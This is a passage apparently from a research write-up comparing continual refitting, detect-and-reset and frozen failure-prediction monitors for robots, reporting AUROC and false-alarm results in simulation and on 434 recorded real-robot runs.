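Continual refitting did slightly better than the frozen monitor in four of the five simulated tests. Detect-and-reset did worse than the frozen monitor in all five and in a sixth used for development, where its drift test raised the alarm a median of 17 episodes late. Restoring the refitted layer to its original weights lowered the AUROC even when done at the exact moment of each change, because it discarded what the monitor had learned from earlier outcomes.

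Refitting can make detection worse when nothing changes. On the real-robot data before the first switch of task or policy version, the refitted monitor's AUROC was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen one. In simulation, the refitted monitor's false-alarm rate was 8% to 9% overall against a target of 10%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when lighting and objects changed together. The real-robot results come from 434 recorded runs, so they do not show how the monitor would perform in live use.

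A test for degradation still needs a fixed reference. An operator can refit the failure predictor after every episode while comparing the robot's success rate with the original reference data.
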